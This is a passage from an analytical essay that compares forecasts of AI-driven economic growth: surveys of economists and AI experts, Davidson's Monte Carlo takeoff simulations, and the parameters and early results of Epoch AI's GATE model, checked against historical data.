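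Respondents first forecast the American economy as they expected it to develop, then made new forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how widely people would use it.

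The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth. The AI experts are company staff and policy researchers combined. The figures for 2030 and 2050 are averages over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
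| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Looking twenty years further ahead doesn't change the economists' overall forecast and raises their forecast under rapid progress by only 0.2 points. It raises the AI experts' forecast under rapid progress by 1.6 points, but the result is still far below 30%.

Even so, 2.5% growth in the late 2040s is optimistic compared with the 1.3% to 1.6% in long-run projections by the CBO and the OECD. Economists were also less certain about the longer period. Under rapid progress, their median range for 2050, which they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure, runs from 1% to 7%.

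*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also summarises why economists expect so little change. They most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some of these reasons are much stronger for 2030 than for 2050. For example, a ten-year wait for a new power station would limit growth in 2030 but not in 2050.

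In the rapid scenario, AI may cost as much as a person in 2030, like the $600,000 machine, so modest growth then is consistent with standard theory. Growth of only 3.5% a year twenty years later is harder to explain unless AI gets cheaper slowly, people still have to do important tasks, or rules keep firms from using AI. Growth may also be slower because people leave the workforce. In this scenario, economists expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and labour productivity to grow by 4% a year, slightly faster than GDP.

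### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that the two sides disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about economics. Karger and his co-authors broke down the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030 and reached the opposite conclusion. About 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3%. The split for 2050 is similar.

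A rough calculation shows why the last number is so small. A quarter of the economists put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and a quarter put it at 20% or more. The median economist thinks rapid progress would raise growth by only 0.8 percentage points, so raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% would change an overall forecast by about 0.1 points. Economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario vary more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

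This result depends on who took part. For someone who expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same change in probability would raise the overall forecast by almost four percentage points. The sample included few such people, and the team capped growth at 10% when pooling the answers to keep extreme forecasts from dominating. The breakdown therefore describes disagreement among economists better than their disagreement with Epoch AI.

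The forecasts are better evidence about that second disagreement. Economists asked to assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks still expect growth of 3.5% two decades later, whereas growth in GATE's default run passes 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks. Better AI alone would not resolve this difference. Cunningham's explanation fits the ten-year estimates better, because several of them assume that AI stays close to its present abilities.

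The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts the team contacted completed it, and the survey website displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to those rates. Respondents may also have pictured the rapid scenario differently, since many assumed in their written answers that robots would progress more slowly than the description said.

Opinions about AI have also changed since the survey began. In February 2026 a separate panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the survey, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts. In July more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Acemoglu, signed an open letter about a possible transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures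 for the AI economy* (2026). Such a transformation would not necessarily be fast, since the Industrial Revolution took generations.

### Looking a century ahead

Growth economists expect little acceleration even over a much longer period. In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson describes a survey in which the average forecast for growth per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year. Every expert saw a 90% chance that average growth would stay below 5%. almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* reports that Besiroglu cited similar results in an October 2025 talk. Leading growth economists, including Charles Jones and Robert Gordon, expected about 2% a year over the coming century, and most gave a range of 1% to 4%.

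Davidson gives three reasons for caution about the survey he describes. The experts rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. The organisers showed them growth rates for the twentieth century but nothing about earlier history or advanced AI. Nobody asked them directly about explosive growth, so they had no chance to discuss outcomes they considered unlikely.

He argues that the answer depends partly on how much of the past a forecaster looks at. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. But growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within a few decades. One simple curve that fits world output since 10,000 BCE implies infinite output by 2047.

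The main objection is that the older pattern stopped. The world economy is roughly 40 times larger than it was in 1900. If the curve still held, growth should have become much faster, but in the richest countries it has stayed at about 2% a year. Estimates of ancient output are also much less reliable than modern statistics.

Davidson accepts that the pattern broke. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he attributes the break to a fall in birth rates, which he says began around 1880. But if he is right, the case for explosive growth depends on AI being able to replace people, and history alone cannot establish that.

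Davidson's better point is that theory doesn't guarantee steady growth either. Most of the models he found that project output to 2100 assume that technology improves at a constant rate. Economists have struggled to explain why growth should stay constant, because most models that try need one parameter to take an exact value. If it is slightly too high or too low, growth accelerates without limit or fades away. Davidson thinks semi-endogenous growth models explain the past century best, and they predict slower growth when the number of researchers stops rising. He therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible.

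The further ahead he forecasts, the more weight he gives to the longer record relative to recent history. That is reasonable, but it gives little support to GATE's dates, because a pattern that unfolded over thousands of years can't show whether growth will take off in 2027 or in 2087.

### Why arguments haven't settled it

Forecasters still disagree when they all answer the same question about the same period. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in any one year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5%, and the median AI expert said 25%.

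The participants then shared their arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' was still 25%. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments in a way that side accepted, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

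Matt Clancy, who took the sceptical side in Asterisk's 2023 debate on explosive growth, concludes in the article that the arguments are weak and that people's starting beliefs determine which side they find convincing. These beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. Economic models do little to change these beliefs, because a model such as Jones and Tonetti's can produce either ordinary or explosive growth depending on its assumptions.

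Weak evidence can leave people disagreeing even when they all reason correctly. Suppose both groups see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. By the rules of probability, someone who gave explosive growth a 5% chance should move to about 10%, and someone who gave it a 25% chance should move to 40%, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to about 30. The evidence would have to be about 20 times as likely under explosive growth to bring the first person to 50%.

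This explanation of why the debate has lasted seems right, but it doesn't make all starting beliefs equally good. An economist who starts from 150 years of steady growth has reliable data about economies in which people did most of the work. The less AI resembles earlier technology, the less useful those data are for predicting its effects.

### How much remains when the dates match

The published range narrows little when forecasts cover the same period. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts of added annual growth over the same ten years and finds a range of 0.1% to 30%. GATE's default results and the OECD's estimate for 2035 can't both be right.

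The time horizon explains much more within a single model. Coey cites Jones and Tonetti's findings that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The 4% gain amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, well within the range of the ten-year estimates. The same model could therefore seem conservative or radical, depending on which of the two results a reader saw.

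GATE's central claim could also be compatible with the ten-year estimates if readers ignore its dates, as Epoch AI's caution suggests they should. Growth could stay near 2% or 3% until 2040, then speed up greatly once AI could do most work cheaply. Moll and Imas likewise limit their doubts about double-digit growth to the next 10 to 15 years.

Timing explains only part of the disagreement. Among economists who assume very capable AI by 2030 and then look ahead to 2050, the median growth forecast is still more than 15 percentage points below the growth GATE produces with 30% of tasks automated. These economists' views differ from GATE's assumptions about how quickly firms would use such AI, how cheap it would become, and how much the remaining human tasks would hold back output.

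## What do simulated ranges of outcomes tell us?

A single growth figure, whether 30% or 3.5%, doesn't show how far off its author thinks it might be. Monte Carlo simulation is one way to show this. The modeller gives each uncertain input a range instead of one value. A computer then picks a random value from each range, runs the model, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

Suppose training compute has to grow by 2, 4 or 8 factors of ten before AI can do all work, and grows by 0.25, 0.5 or 1 factor of ten a year, with each value equally likely. Dividing the required growth by the yearly growth gives nine equally likely results: 2 years once, 4 years twice, 8 years three times, 16 years twice and 32 years once. The median is 8 years, the same as the result from the two middle values, 4 and 0.5, but a third of the cases take 16 years or more. A model with dozens of inputs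 has too many combinations to list, so modellers draw the input values at random.

### Davidson's 10,000 runs

The best-known use of this method in AI forecasting is *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023). Epoch AI ran Davidson's model 10,000 times to estimate when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, and how long it would take to go from 20% of those tasks to 100%.

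For almost every input, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and the aggressive value, so none could fall outside the range Davidson had chosen.

The evidence behind these values was often thin. The FLOP gap here means how much more training compute AI needs to perform all cognitive tasks than to perform 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times more, but he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. One piece of evidence was that people with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher. Extending that "heroically" to a brain ten times larger suggests a gap of 10 to 100 times. Another was the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about 300 times more training compute. Davidson guessed that two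 more jumps of that size might be enough, which suggests a gap of about 100,000 times.

He based his estimate of the training compute needed for full automation on Cotra's 2020 comparison with biology. He raised her figures tenfold because doing every cognitive task is a higher bar than the one she used. He also lowered from 10% to 4% the probability that AI needs more computation than evolution did.

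The simulation also discarded and replaced any draw that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This ruled out many wide gaps, because if full automation needs little compute and the gap is wide, AI should already be doing a lot of work. The median gap fell from 4 factors of ten to 3.3.

The table shows the results, along with those of a second set of runs in which Davidson lowered the median training compute from about 10^36 operations to 10^31.

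| Share of runs that finish sooner | Year AI could do all cognitive tasks | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks | Year, with less training compute | Years from 20% to 100%, with less training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2030 | 0.8 | 2027 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2033 | 1.2 | 2029 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2.9 | 2034 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070 | 7.6 | 2044 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2055 | 6.1 |

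The two columns for the number of years leave out runs that don't reach full automation by 2100, which make up about a tenth of the main set. Many of those runs are probably slow, so the true spread is wider than these columns show.

In the model's main runs, the median doubling time for world output is 21 years when full automation is ten years away, 8.4 years when it is five years away, and 2.4 years (growth of about 33% a year) when it is two years away. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because his model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

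### What has changed since 2023

These dates reflect one careful forecaster's beliefs in mid-2023, and several of the inputs now look too cautious. Davidson assumed that the algorithms for training highly capable AI become twice as efficient every two and a half years. He noted that faster progress would bring full automation forward by two to five years. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain, which means that efficiency doubles in less than five months. Spending on chips has also risen much faster than his rule allowed.

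Events so far have tested the results very little, and a forecast this wide can stay consistent with events for decades. At the end of 2026, AI still can't do every cognitive task, but that rules out only a few percent of the main runs and just under a tenth of the runs with less training compute.

### The spread comes from the forecaster

Nobody has observed any of the 10,000 results in a chart of simulated outcomes, even though the chart looks like a measurement. Davidson's median date moved from 2043 to 2034 between his two sets of runs without any new facts about AI. He had changed his assumption about one input to reflect the views of people who think AI needs less training.

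Even the median depends on how he chose the ranges. With every input at its best guess, going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about five years, compared with about three in the median run. He rejected the draws with wide gaps, which accounts for about one year of the difference. Most of the rest arises because his ranges include cases where AI research is much easier to automate than other work, which speeds everything up.

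Assumptions about which inputs move together matter as much as the ranges. Suppose a result is the product of two inputs, each uncertain by three factors of ten. Here that means one standard deviation, so the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying within a factor of 1,000 of the best guess. The uncertainty of the result, also in factors of ten, is

√(3² + 3² + 2 × r × 3 × 3)

where r is the correlation, which is 0 if the inputs are independent and 1 if they always move together. The answer is 4.2 in the first case and 6 in the second. Assuming that the inputs move together therefore makes the range about 40% wider, although neither input has become any less certain. With ten such inputs, the same assumption would more than triple the width.

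Davidson assumed that the growth rates of different kinds of AI spending are strongly correlated. He also assumed that if full automation takes more training compute, the gap tends to be wider and spending tends to grow more slowly. A higher compute requirement, a wider gap and slower spending growth all lengthen the transition. Because they tend to occur in the same runs, they make the slowest transitions even slower, while their opposites make the fastest ones even faster. He later judged that he had set the correlations too high, which made the extremes too extreme. But his rule that no input can leave its range makes them too mild, and nobody knows which error is larger.

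### Low, middle and high settings in GATE

Users of GATE can change each input by hand or load a ready-made set. *GATE* mentions sets with every input at its median, 5th percentile or 95th percentile. A 95th percentile input is higher than 95% of the values that Epoch AI considers plausible.

Setting several inputs to extreme values at once gives a result that is far more extreme than any one of them. If two independent inputs matter equally and follow bell curves, setting both to their 95th percentile gives a result that random draws would exceed only 1% of the time. With ten such inputs, only about one draw in ten million would exceed the result. The low and high sets are therefore useful for exploring the model's limits, but they don't give a range that has a 90% chance of containing the truth.

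The ranges are also uncertain. By default, Epoch AI assumes that software can eventually become 10,000 times more efficient than in 2025. The paper gives a range of 50 times to 100 million times, while the model's documentation gives 100 times to a trillion times. Both ranges rely on the same rough arguments, including a comparison with the human brain that suggests room for a trillionfold gain and an extrapolation of recent progress that suggests 10,000-fold. Drawing this input at random would produce very different results depending on which range was used.

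Epoch AI warns that the method it uses to find the planner's best choices in GATE becomes unreliable for some combinations of inputs. If inputs were drawn at random, some of the spread in results could also come from computing errors.

### A planner who fears stagnation

GATE's option for uncertainty instead keeps the inputs fixed and makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. The user supplies up to 20 possible automation paths and gives each a probability. The paths start out the same but level off at different shares of tasks automated. The planner chooses the investment that gives the highest expected welfare across the paths, and revises its beliefs whenever automation passes the share at which one of them levels off.

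In Epoch AI's example, investors start with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it reaches 100%. Once AI can do more than half of tasks, the first path is impossible. Under the paper's rule, the other two keep their 3:2 ratio, so their probabilities become 60% and 40%. The documentation gives 55% and 45% because it splits the lost 50% equally, which isn't how probabilities update. Once automation passes 80%, the probability that it will reach 100% of tasks becomes 100%.

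The simulated economy always follows the highest path on the list. In this example the planner starts out thinking that full automation has only a 20% chance, yet it happens every time. By the planner's own beliefs, automation should on average stop at

0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 100% = 69%

of tasks. The planner can fear stagnation, and invests less because of it, but stagnation never comes. Epoch AI chose this because it wanted to study the transition to full automation.

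The option can therefore show how much doubt slows investment, which is what Potlogea and Ho used it for. It can't show how often investors would be disappointed or how much they would lose, which someone worried about an AI bubble would want to know. A user could get closer to those answers by running the model once for each possible stopping point and weighting the results by their probabilities.

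### How mainstream forecasters show uncertainty

Central banks often publish fan charts, in which bands around the central forecast widen further into the future. The width is usually based on the bank's past errors, sometimes with an adjustment for current risks. If forecasts of next year's growth have typically missed by 1.5 percentage points, a forecast of 2% gets a band from 0.5% to 3.5%, which should contain the true figure about two-thirds of the time. Anyone can check this later by counting how often the true figure fell within such bands.

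That is a much stronger claim than Davidson could make, but it covers only the kinds of surprise that have already happened. The past errors behind the chart come entirely from economies in which people did most of the work. The chart is therefore not evidence against growth of 30%, even though it implies that such growth, at almost 19 times the typical error away from the forecast, is practically impossible.

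Many central banks also use models that economists have estimated from data. The economists start with a range for each uncertain number, as Davidson did, and then give more weight to values that make the model fit decades of figures for output, inflation and wages. A well-known example is Frank Smets and Raf Wouters's 2007 model of the American economy, which Epoch AI cites in support of GATE's value for risk aversion. The remaining range shows how uncertain each number still is after this fitting, provided that the model's equations are right.

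Davidson does a crude version of this step when he rejects some draws. A thorough version might not narrow his results much, because estimation helps only with inputs that affect what economists have already observed. If no data bear on how much compute full automation takes, estimation leaves the range for that input as wide as before.

The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios avoid the problem because they have no probabilities attached. Korinek and colleagues explain that the scenarios are meant to let readers compare the consequences of different assumptions. Readers can learn what would have to be true of AI for growth to reach 15%, but not how likely that growth is.

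People who have to plan still need some idea of the odds, and may assume the middle scenario is the most likely because it is in the middle. According to Anthropic, about 10% of the adults in the accompanying survey hold views in line with the extreme scenario. This figure describes how opinion varies, but planners could misread it as a 10% chance that the scenario will happen.

Scenarios can still be compared with events. Korinek told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities improve, how fast it spreads and how much it raises productivity. The three scenarios differ in their assumptions about these factors. Growth will be a poorer guide at first, because other economic shocks could hide AI's effect until the scenarios diverge further towards 2030.

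### Every draw uses the same equations

Random draws account for uncertainty about a model's numbers, but not about which equations it should contain or what it leaves out, because every run uses the same equations. *GATE* likewise warns that trying different inputs can't fully address its model's structural limitations.

GATE, for example, uses a straight-line rule for automation. Drawing the FLOP gap at random changes the line's slope but keeps it straight, so no number of runs would produce a world in which the last few tasks take as much compute as all the others.

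The same applies to findings that seem robust because they hold across many settings. The announcement of *GATE* reports that even under conservative assumptions, such as modest returns to research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. But all the settings share the assumption that enough compute and innovation will eventually automate any task.

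Potlogea and Ho conclude from their simulations that people who are very confident either way about explosive growth are probably wrong. An example would be someone who puts the chance that growth above 30% a year is possible by 2100 at less than 1% or more than 99%. Their advice to be less certain is sensible, but it depends on judgement about the model, because the simulations don't produce a probability of explosive growth.

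Changing a model's structure can affect its forecast as much as changing its numbers. Davidson's median date of 2043 is ten years earlier than the 2053 he reports for Cotra's framework, although both use the same distribution for training compute. His model lets AI speed up AI research, lets spending rise further, and lets developers make up for less training by running AI for longer. He also mentions a simpler model in which the transition takes six months to two years. The history of chess, Go and checkers suggests a slower transition, since programs took decades to go from the weakest human play to the strongest.

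Davidson therefore adjusted his results using his own judgment. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a transition in under a year, mostly in case AI improves in a sudden jump. He also made transitions in general about 30% longer, because real companies take time to gather data and put AI to use. The median stayed at three years, but the range he thought 80% likely to contain the answer widened from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years.

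A more formal approach is to run several models and give each a weight. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a model that predicts 30% growth and a 70% chance to one that predicts 2.5%. The average is 10.75%, which is unlikely under either model, so it is better to report both results and their weights. The weights are still a matter of judgement, and the method covers only existing models.

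### The case for simulating anyway

Nobody has a record of past errors in forecasting full automation, so forecasters can't draw the usual kind of fan chart. They can instead give one number, give no probabilities, or give a range and state openly that it is a judgement. Giving one number can mislead readers the most. For example, readers can't tell from GATE's default figure of 23% growth in 2027 that the model's own developers doubt it, whereas a wide range would make that doubt clear.

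Simulation also helps forecasters see what their views on individual inputs imply together, which is hard to work out mentally even when each view is reasonable. Davidson's filter caught combinations of inputs that contradicted what AI could do at the time. His runs also showed that a narrow gap makes the transition faster but delays its end, since weaker AI then does less to speed up research. Golub makes a similar point about GATE in his review for Epoch AI, arguing that modelling has to start somewhere and that explicit equations give critics "a starting point to argue about".

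The simulations may be most useful for identifying which inputs matter. Davidson moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. Training compute for full automation had the largest effect on the speed of the transition, followed in order by the FLOP gap, how much progress slows when more researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. In Epoch AI's experience with GATE, the most important inputs are likewise training compute, the FLOP gap and the returns to research.

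This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because GATE took several of these ideas and values from Cotra and Davidson. An input can also rank highly just because its range is wide, but the ranking still shows where better evidence would narrow the forecast most. Halving the uncertainty about training compute would narrow either model's forecast far more than a better estimate of how fast ordinary machinery wears out.

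## How are the numbers chosen, and can past data test them?

Economists choose the numbers in a model in two main ways. In calibration, they pick values that make the model match selected facts. The textbook production function, for example, gives capital an exponent of 0.3 because the owners of capital receive about 30% of income. In estimation, they use a computer to search for the values that best fit decades of data. Either way, the model will match the data used to build it, so a good match proves little. In an out-of-sample test, which is harder to pass, economists set the numbers using only part of the data and then compare the model's forecasts with the rest.

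Smets and Wouters tested their 2007 model of the American economy by fitting it to data up to the end of 1989 and forecasting output, inflation and other series for the next few years. They repeated this with longer and longer samples, up to 2004. The forecasts were about as accurate as those of a purely statistical method, and often better at longer horizons.

Economists can't test a forecast of full automation this way because no economy has been fully automated. They can still ask where each number comes from and whether the model describes today's economy.

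### Where GATE's numbers come from

The appendix of *GATE* gives a default, a range and a reason for most of the model's inputs. The table lists the most important inputs, starting with those based most directly on data.

| Parameter | Default | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations a year from one dollar of chips | 10^18 | 10^17 to 10^19 | Speed and price of Nvidia's H100 |
| Chips lost each year | 30% | None given | Failures in the Titan supercomputer |
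| Time needed to expand chip production | 2 years | 1 to 4 years | 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 |
| Spending on chips in the first year | $200 billion | $50 billion to $800 billion | Spending by large AI firms in 2024 |
| Risk aversion | 1.45 | 1 to 6 | A review of 2,735 earlier estimates |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 | Graphics chips and research spending, 2006 to 2022 |
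| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 0.5 to 3 | Studies of several fields, including computer vision and chess |
| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Studies of how easily capital replaces labour |
| Tasks AI can do at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% | Computing's share of world output, and past US automation |
| Operations a year to replace a worker on the hardest tasks | 10^24 | 10^22 to 10^26 | An estimate for the human brain, raised 10 to 100 times |
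| Steepness of chip adjustment costs | 4 | 3 to 5 | Judgement that chips are harder to expand than other capital |
| Training compute for full automation | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 | Cotra's comparison with biology |
| FLOP gap | 55% | 40% to 80% | A guess at where ten more years of growth would lead |
| Research wedge (optional) | 8 | 2 to 20 | None given |

The starting share of automated tasks is the only number in the automation rule that Epoch AI matched to a figure for the whole economy. Spending on computing rose from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s. Epoch AI calculated that, for computing to earn that much in GATE, machines would have to be doing 10% of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar figure for the change in American work between 1987 and 2017.

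The return to research is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. A return of 5.2 for hardware means that doubling the effort eventually brings 5.2 doublings in computing power per dollar. Effort grows by a smaller proportion than spending, though, because a sudden rise in spending partly goes into higher salaries. Epoch AI assumes that doubling the budget raises effort by only about 27%. That lowers the return on spending to about 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software, the values that the paper's exponents imply.

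Epoch AI's documentation, however, lists the full 5.2 and 1.25 as the model's defaults. The difference matters most for software. According to the documentation, a return above 1 allows progress to keep accelerating, while a return below 1 makes it slow down even as investment grows. It is therefore unclear from the two documents whether GATE's return to software research is above or below 1.

The appendix also seems to underestimate current world spending on AI software research. Its figure of $5 billion a year is based on 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each. If the true figure were $50 billion, raising spending to $1 trillion would be a 20-fold increase instead of a 200-fold one. Under GATE's rule, software progress would then speed up by about 50% at first, instead of doubling.

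GATE sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.6, based on studies of how easily the whole economy replaces labour with capital, which find elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in the tasks machines already do, and also give them tasks that people used to do. The studies' estimates include both responses, but GATE's parameter should include only the first. The true elasticity between tasks is therefore probably lower than 0.6, which would make bottlenecks stronger.

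Jones and Tonetti start from the same kind of evidence but choose a lower value, which the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives as 0.2. This is still within GATE's range, but with 90% of tasks automated and workers free to move, effective labour could rise about 18-fold, compared with 350-fold at GATE's default. The 0.5 used by Korinek and colleagues is not much better supported. They trace it to one study of three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below one to above one.

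The numbers that determine when automation happens are the weakest. For the FLOP gap, Epoch AI assumed that training runs would grow by five orders of magnitude over a decade and that wide automation would start about then. But it also estimates that training runs have recently grown four- to fivefold a year, which would give six or seven orders of magnitude over a decade. The same reasoning would then put the gap between 35% and 45%, near the bottom of the range or below it, so automation would start later and finish faster.

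The appendix explains what the research wedge does but cites no source for its default of 8 or for its range. *GATE* states in its conclusion that there is very little evidence for many key parameters, including those for research, automation and substitution between tasks.

### Running GATE without AI

GATE fails a simple test for any growth model, which is to reproduce ordinary growth, because it leaves out general TFP growth. If AI stopped improving, output in the model would eventually grow only as fast as the population, by 0.25% a year. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year for decades, mostly without AI.

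GATE's starting values are also poorly matched. The model begins with $450 trillion of ordinary capital and $110 trillion of annual output. With a capital exponent of 0.35, an extra dollar of capital produces 0.35 × 110 ÷ 450, or 8.6 cents a year. Depreciation takes 6.5 cents, leaving a net return of 2.1%. That is below the planner's 5% discount rate, so without AI the planner would not replace all the capital that wears out, and output per person would eventually fall by about 15%.

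Most of this problem comes from the estimate of the capital stock. Epoch AI divided yearly saving of $27 trillion by a depreciation rate of 6%, which gives $450 trillion but is correct only if capital isn't growing. If capital grows by 3% a year, saving has to cover both depreciation and growth. Dividing by 9% instead gives a capital stock of $300 trillion, and the return would be 6.3%.

This also affects the results for AI. Because ordinary investment earns only 2.1%, the planner probably spends more on chips in the first year than it otherwise would. The low return can't be the main reason for that spending, because full automation is worth so much in the model. But Epoch AI could have found the error by running the model with AI switched off.

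Korinek and colleagues first modelled an economy without AI, then measured AI's effects against it. In this baseline, new ideas make only workers more productive, which keeps growth and labour's share of income steady. The numbers are also consistent with one another. Capital receives 40% of income and is worth 3.5 times GDP, so it earns 11.4% a year, close to the 11.5% needed to cover a normal return and depreciation.

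A good description of normal times is useful because any change in the results then comes from AI and not from a faulty starting point. But it provides no evidence about the AI part of the model, because Korinek and colleagues could not have learned from past data what to assume about AI in 2030.

### GATE's first two years

GATE's simulations start in 2025, so its early results can already be compared with events. In the model, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI that year, dozens of times what companies actually spent. The announcement of *GATE* puts the investment at a slightly lower share of world output than this figure implies, and describes such a result as unrealistic.

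Actual spending grew quickly, however. GATE's starting value of $200 billion a year was about right for 2024 but less than half the 2025 total, if that total includes both the five largest companies' spending and the $38 billion that Wachter and Wachter count for xAI and four smaller data-centre firms. If spending kept doubling every year, it would reach $25 trillion around 2031. That would take most of the money the world now saves, so the doubling would almost certainly stop first.

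The documentation explains the mismatch by saying that GATE calculates the best possible investments, which can be very different from today's. This is a fair description of the method, but it also means that low actual spending can't count as evidence against the model, since Epoch AI can always reply that investors are making a mistake.

Growth is a better test, because GATE is supposed to show what would happen to output. World output grew by about 3% in 2025, with no sign of a break from trend. In the United States, AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in the year to the end of 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter, and business spending on equipment would have fallen without it. But AI's contribution came from building data centres rather than from work done by digital workers.

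*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that US productivity growth doubled in 2025, and that a Stanford researcher sees this as the start of a "harvest phase" for AI. One good year is weak evidence, because productivity growth often jumps and falls back. Even if the gain lasts, it would be about as large as the more optimistic ten-year estimates and far smaller than any gain in GATE. GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 can be tested within about a year.

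### What the past can say about the future

Some economists have tested parts of the argument for explosive growth against history. In the best-known attempt, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus argued that whether growth explodes depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, and that this should show up in spending.

Suppose the price of computing falls to a sixteenth of its old level. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is 1.25, firms use so much more computing that their spending on it doubles relative to other inputs. If the elasticity is 0.5, relative spending falls to a quarter of its old level. If the price keeps falling, computing gradually comes to account for nearly all spending in the first case, and growth can accelerate without limit. In the second case, computing's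 share of spending shrinks toward zero, so further price drops add little to growth.

Nordhaus looked for this and other signs, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for capital, and concluded that a singularity was not near. According to a comment in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, five of his seven tests failed and the other two put a singularity more than a century away. Another commenter objects that he used a fairly short run of data and a model with strong assumptions about how technology changes.

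The objection has some merit because Nordhaus measured how well ordinary computers and software replaced other inputs, and they could do only a narrow range of tasks. If AI can do many more, the elasticity could rise, and past trends would not predict the increase. His method is still useful because anyone can repeat it as new data arrive. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats it every month. It tracks growth, interest rates and the share of costs that goes to computers and software, and on 1 July 2026 it reported no decisive evidence of a transformation.

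Past research supports one of GATE's numbers surprisingly well. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors compared research effort with results in many fields. They found that overall American research productivity halves about every 13 years. The number of components on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

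An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. With GATE's return of 5.2, that should produce about 22 doublings in efficiency. Components per chip, doubling every two years for 43 years, doubled 21 or 22 times. The check isn't fully independent, because the 5.2 relies partly on data from Bloom and colleagues, but most of the 43 years came before the period used to estimate it. Components per chip is also a different measure from computing power per dollar.

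The assumption about salaries fits the past data much less well. If doubling the budget raised effort by only 27%, chip companies would have had to increase their research budgets more than 3,000-fold over those 43 years, far more than they did. Salaries may well absorb much of a sudden increase in spending, but over decades more people train as engineers. With the exponents in the paper, GATE therefore probably understates what research spending can achieve in the long run.

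Jones and Tonetti instead estimate how much past growth came from automation, then run their model forward. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two gave in February, puts that share at around half.

This method ties the forecast to real data but doesn't test the model. Growth accounting always explains all of past growth, because it assigns whatever one cause doesn't explain to another. The results also depend on difficult measurements. In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people on the same tasks. Another version gives 5, and they warn in the draft that their numbers may change. Improving machines in Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy would add 0.14 percentage points to annual growth if the figure is 3, and 0.23 if it is 5.

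### Do interest rates rule out fast growth?

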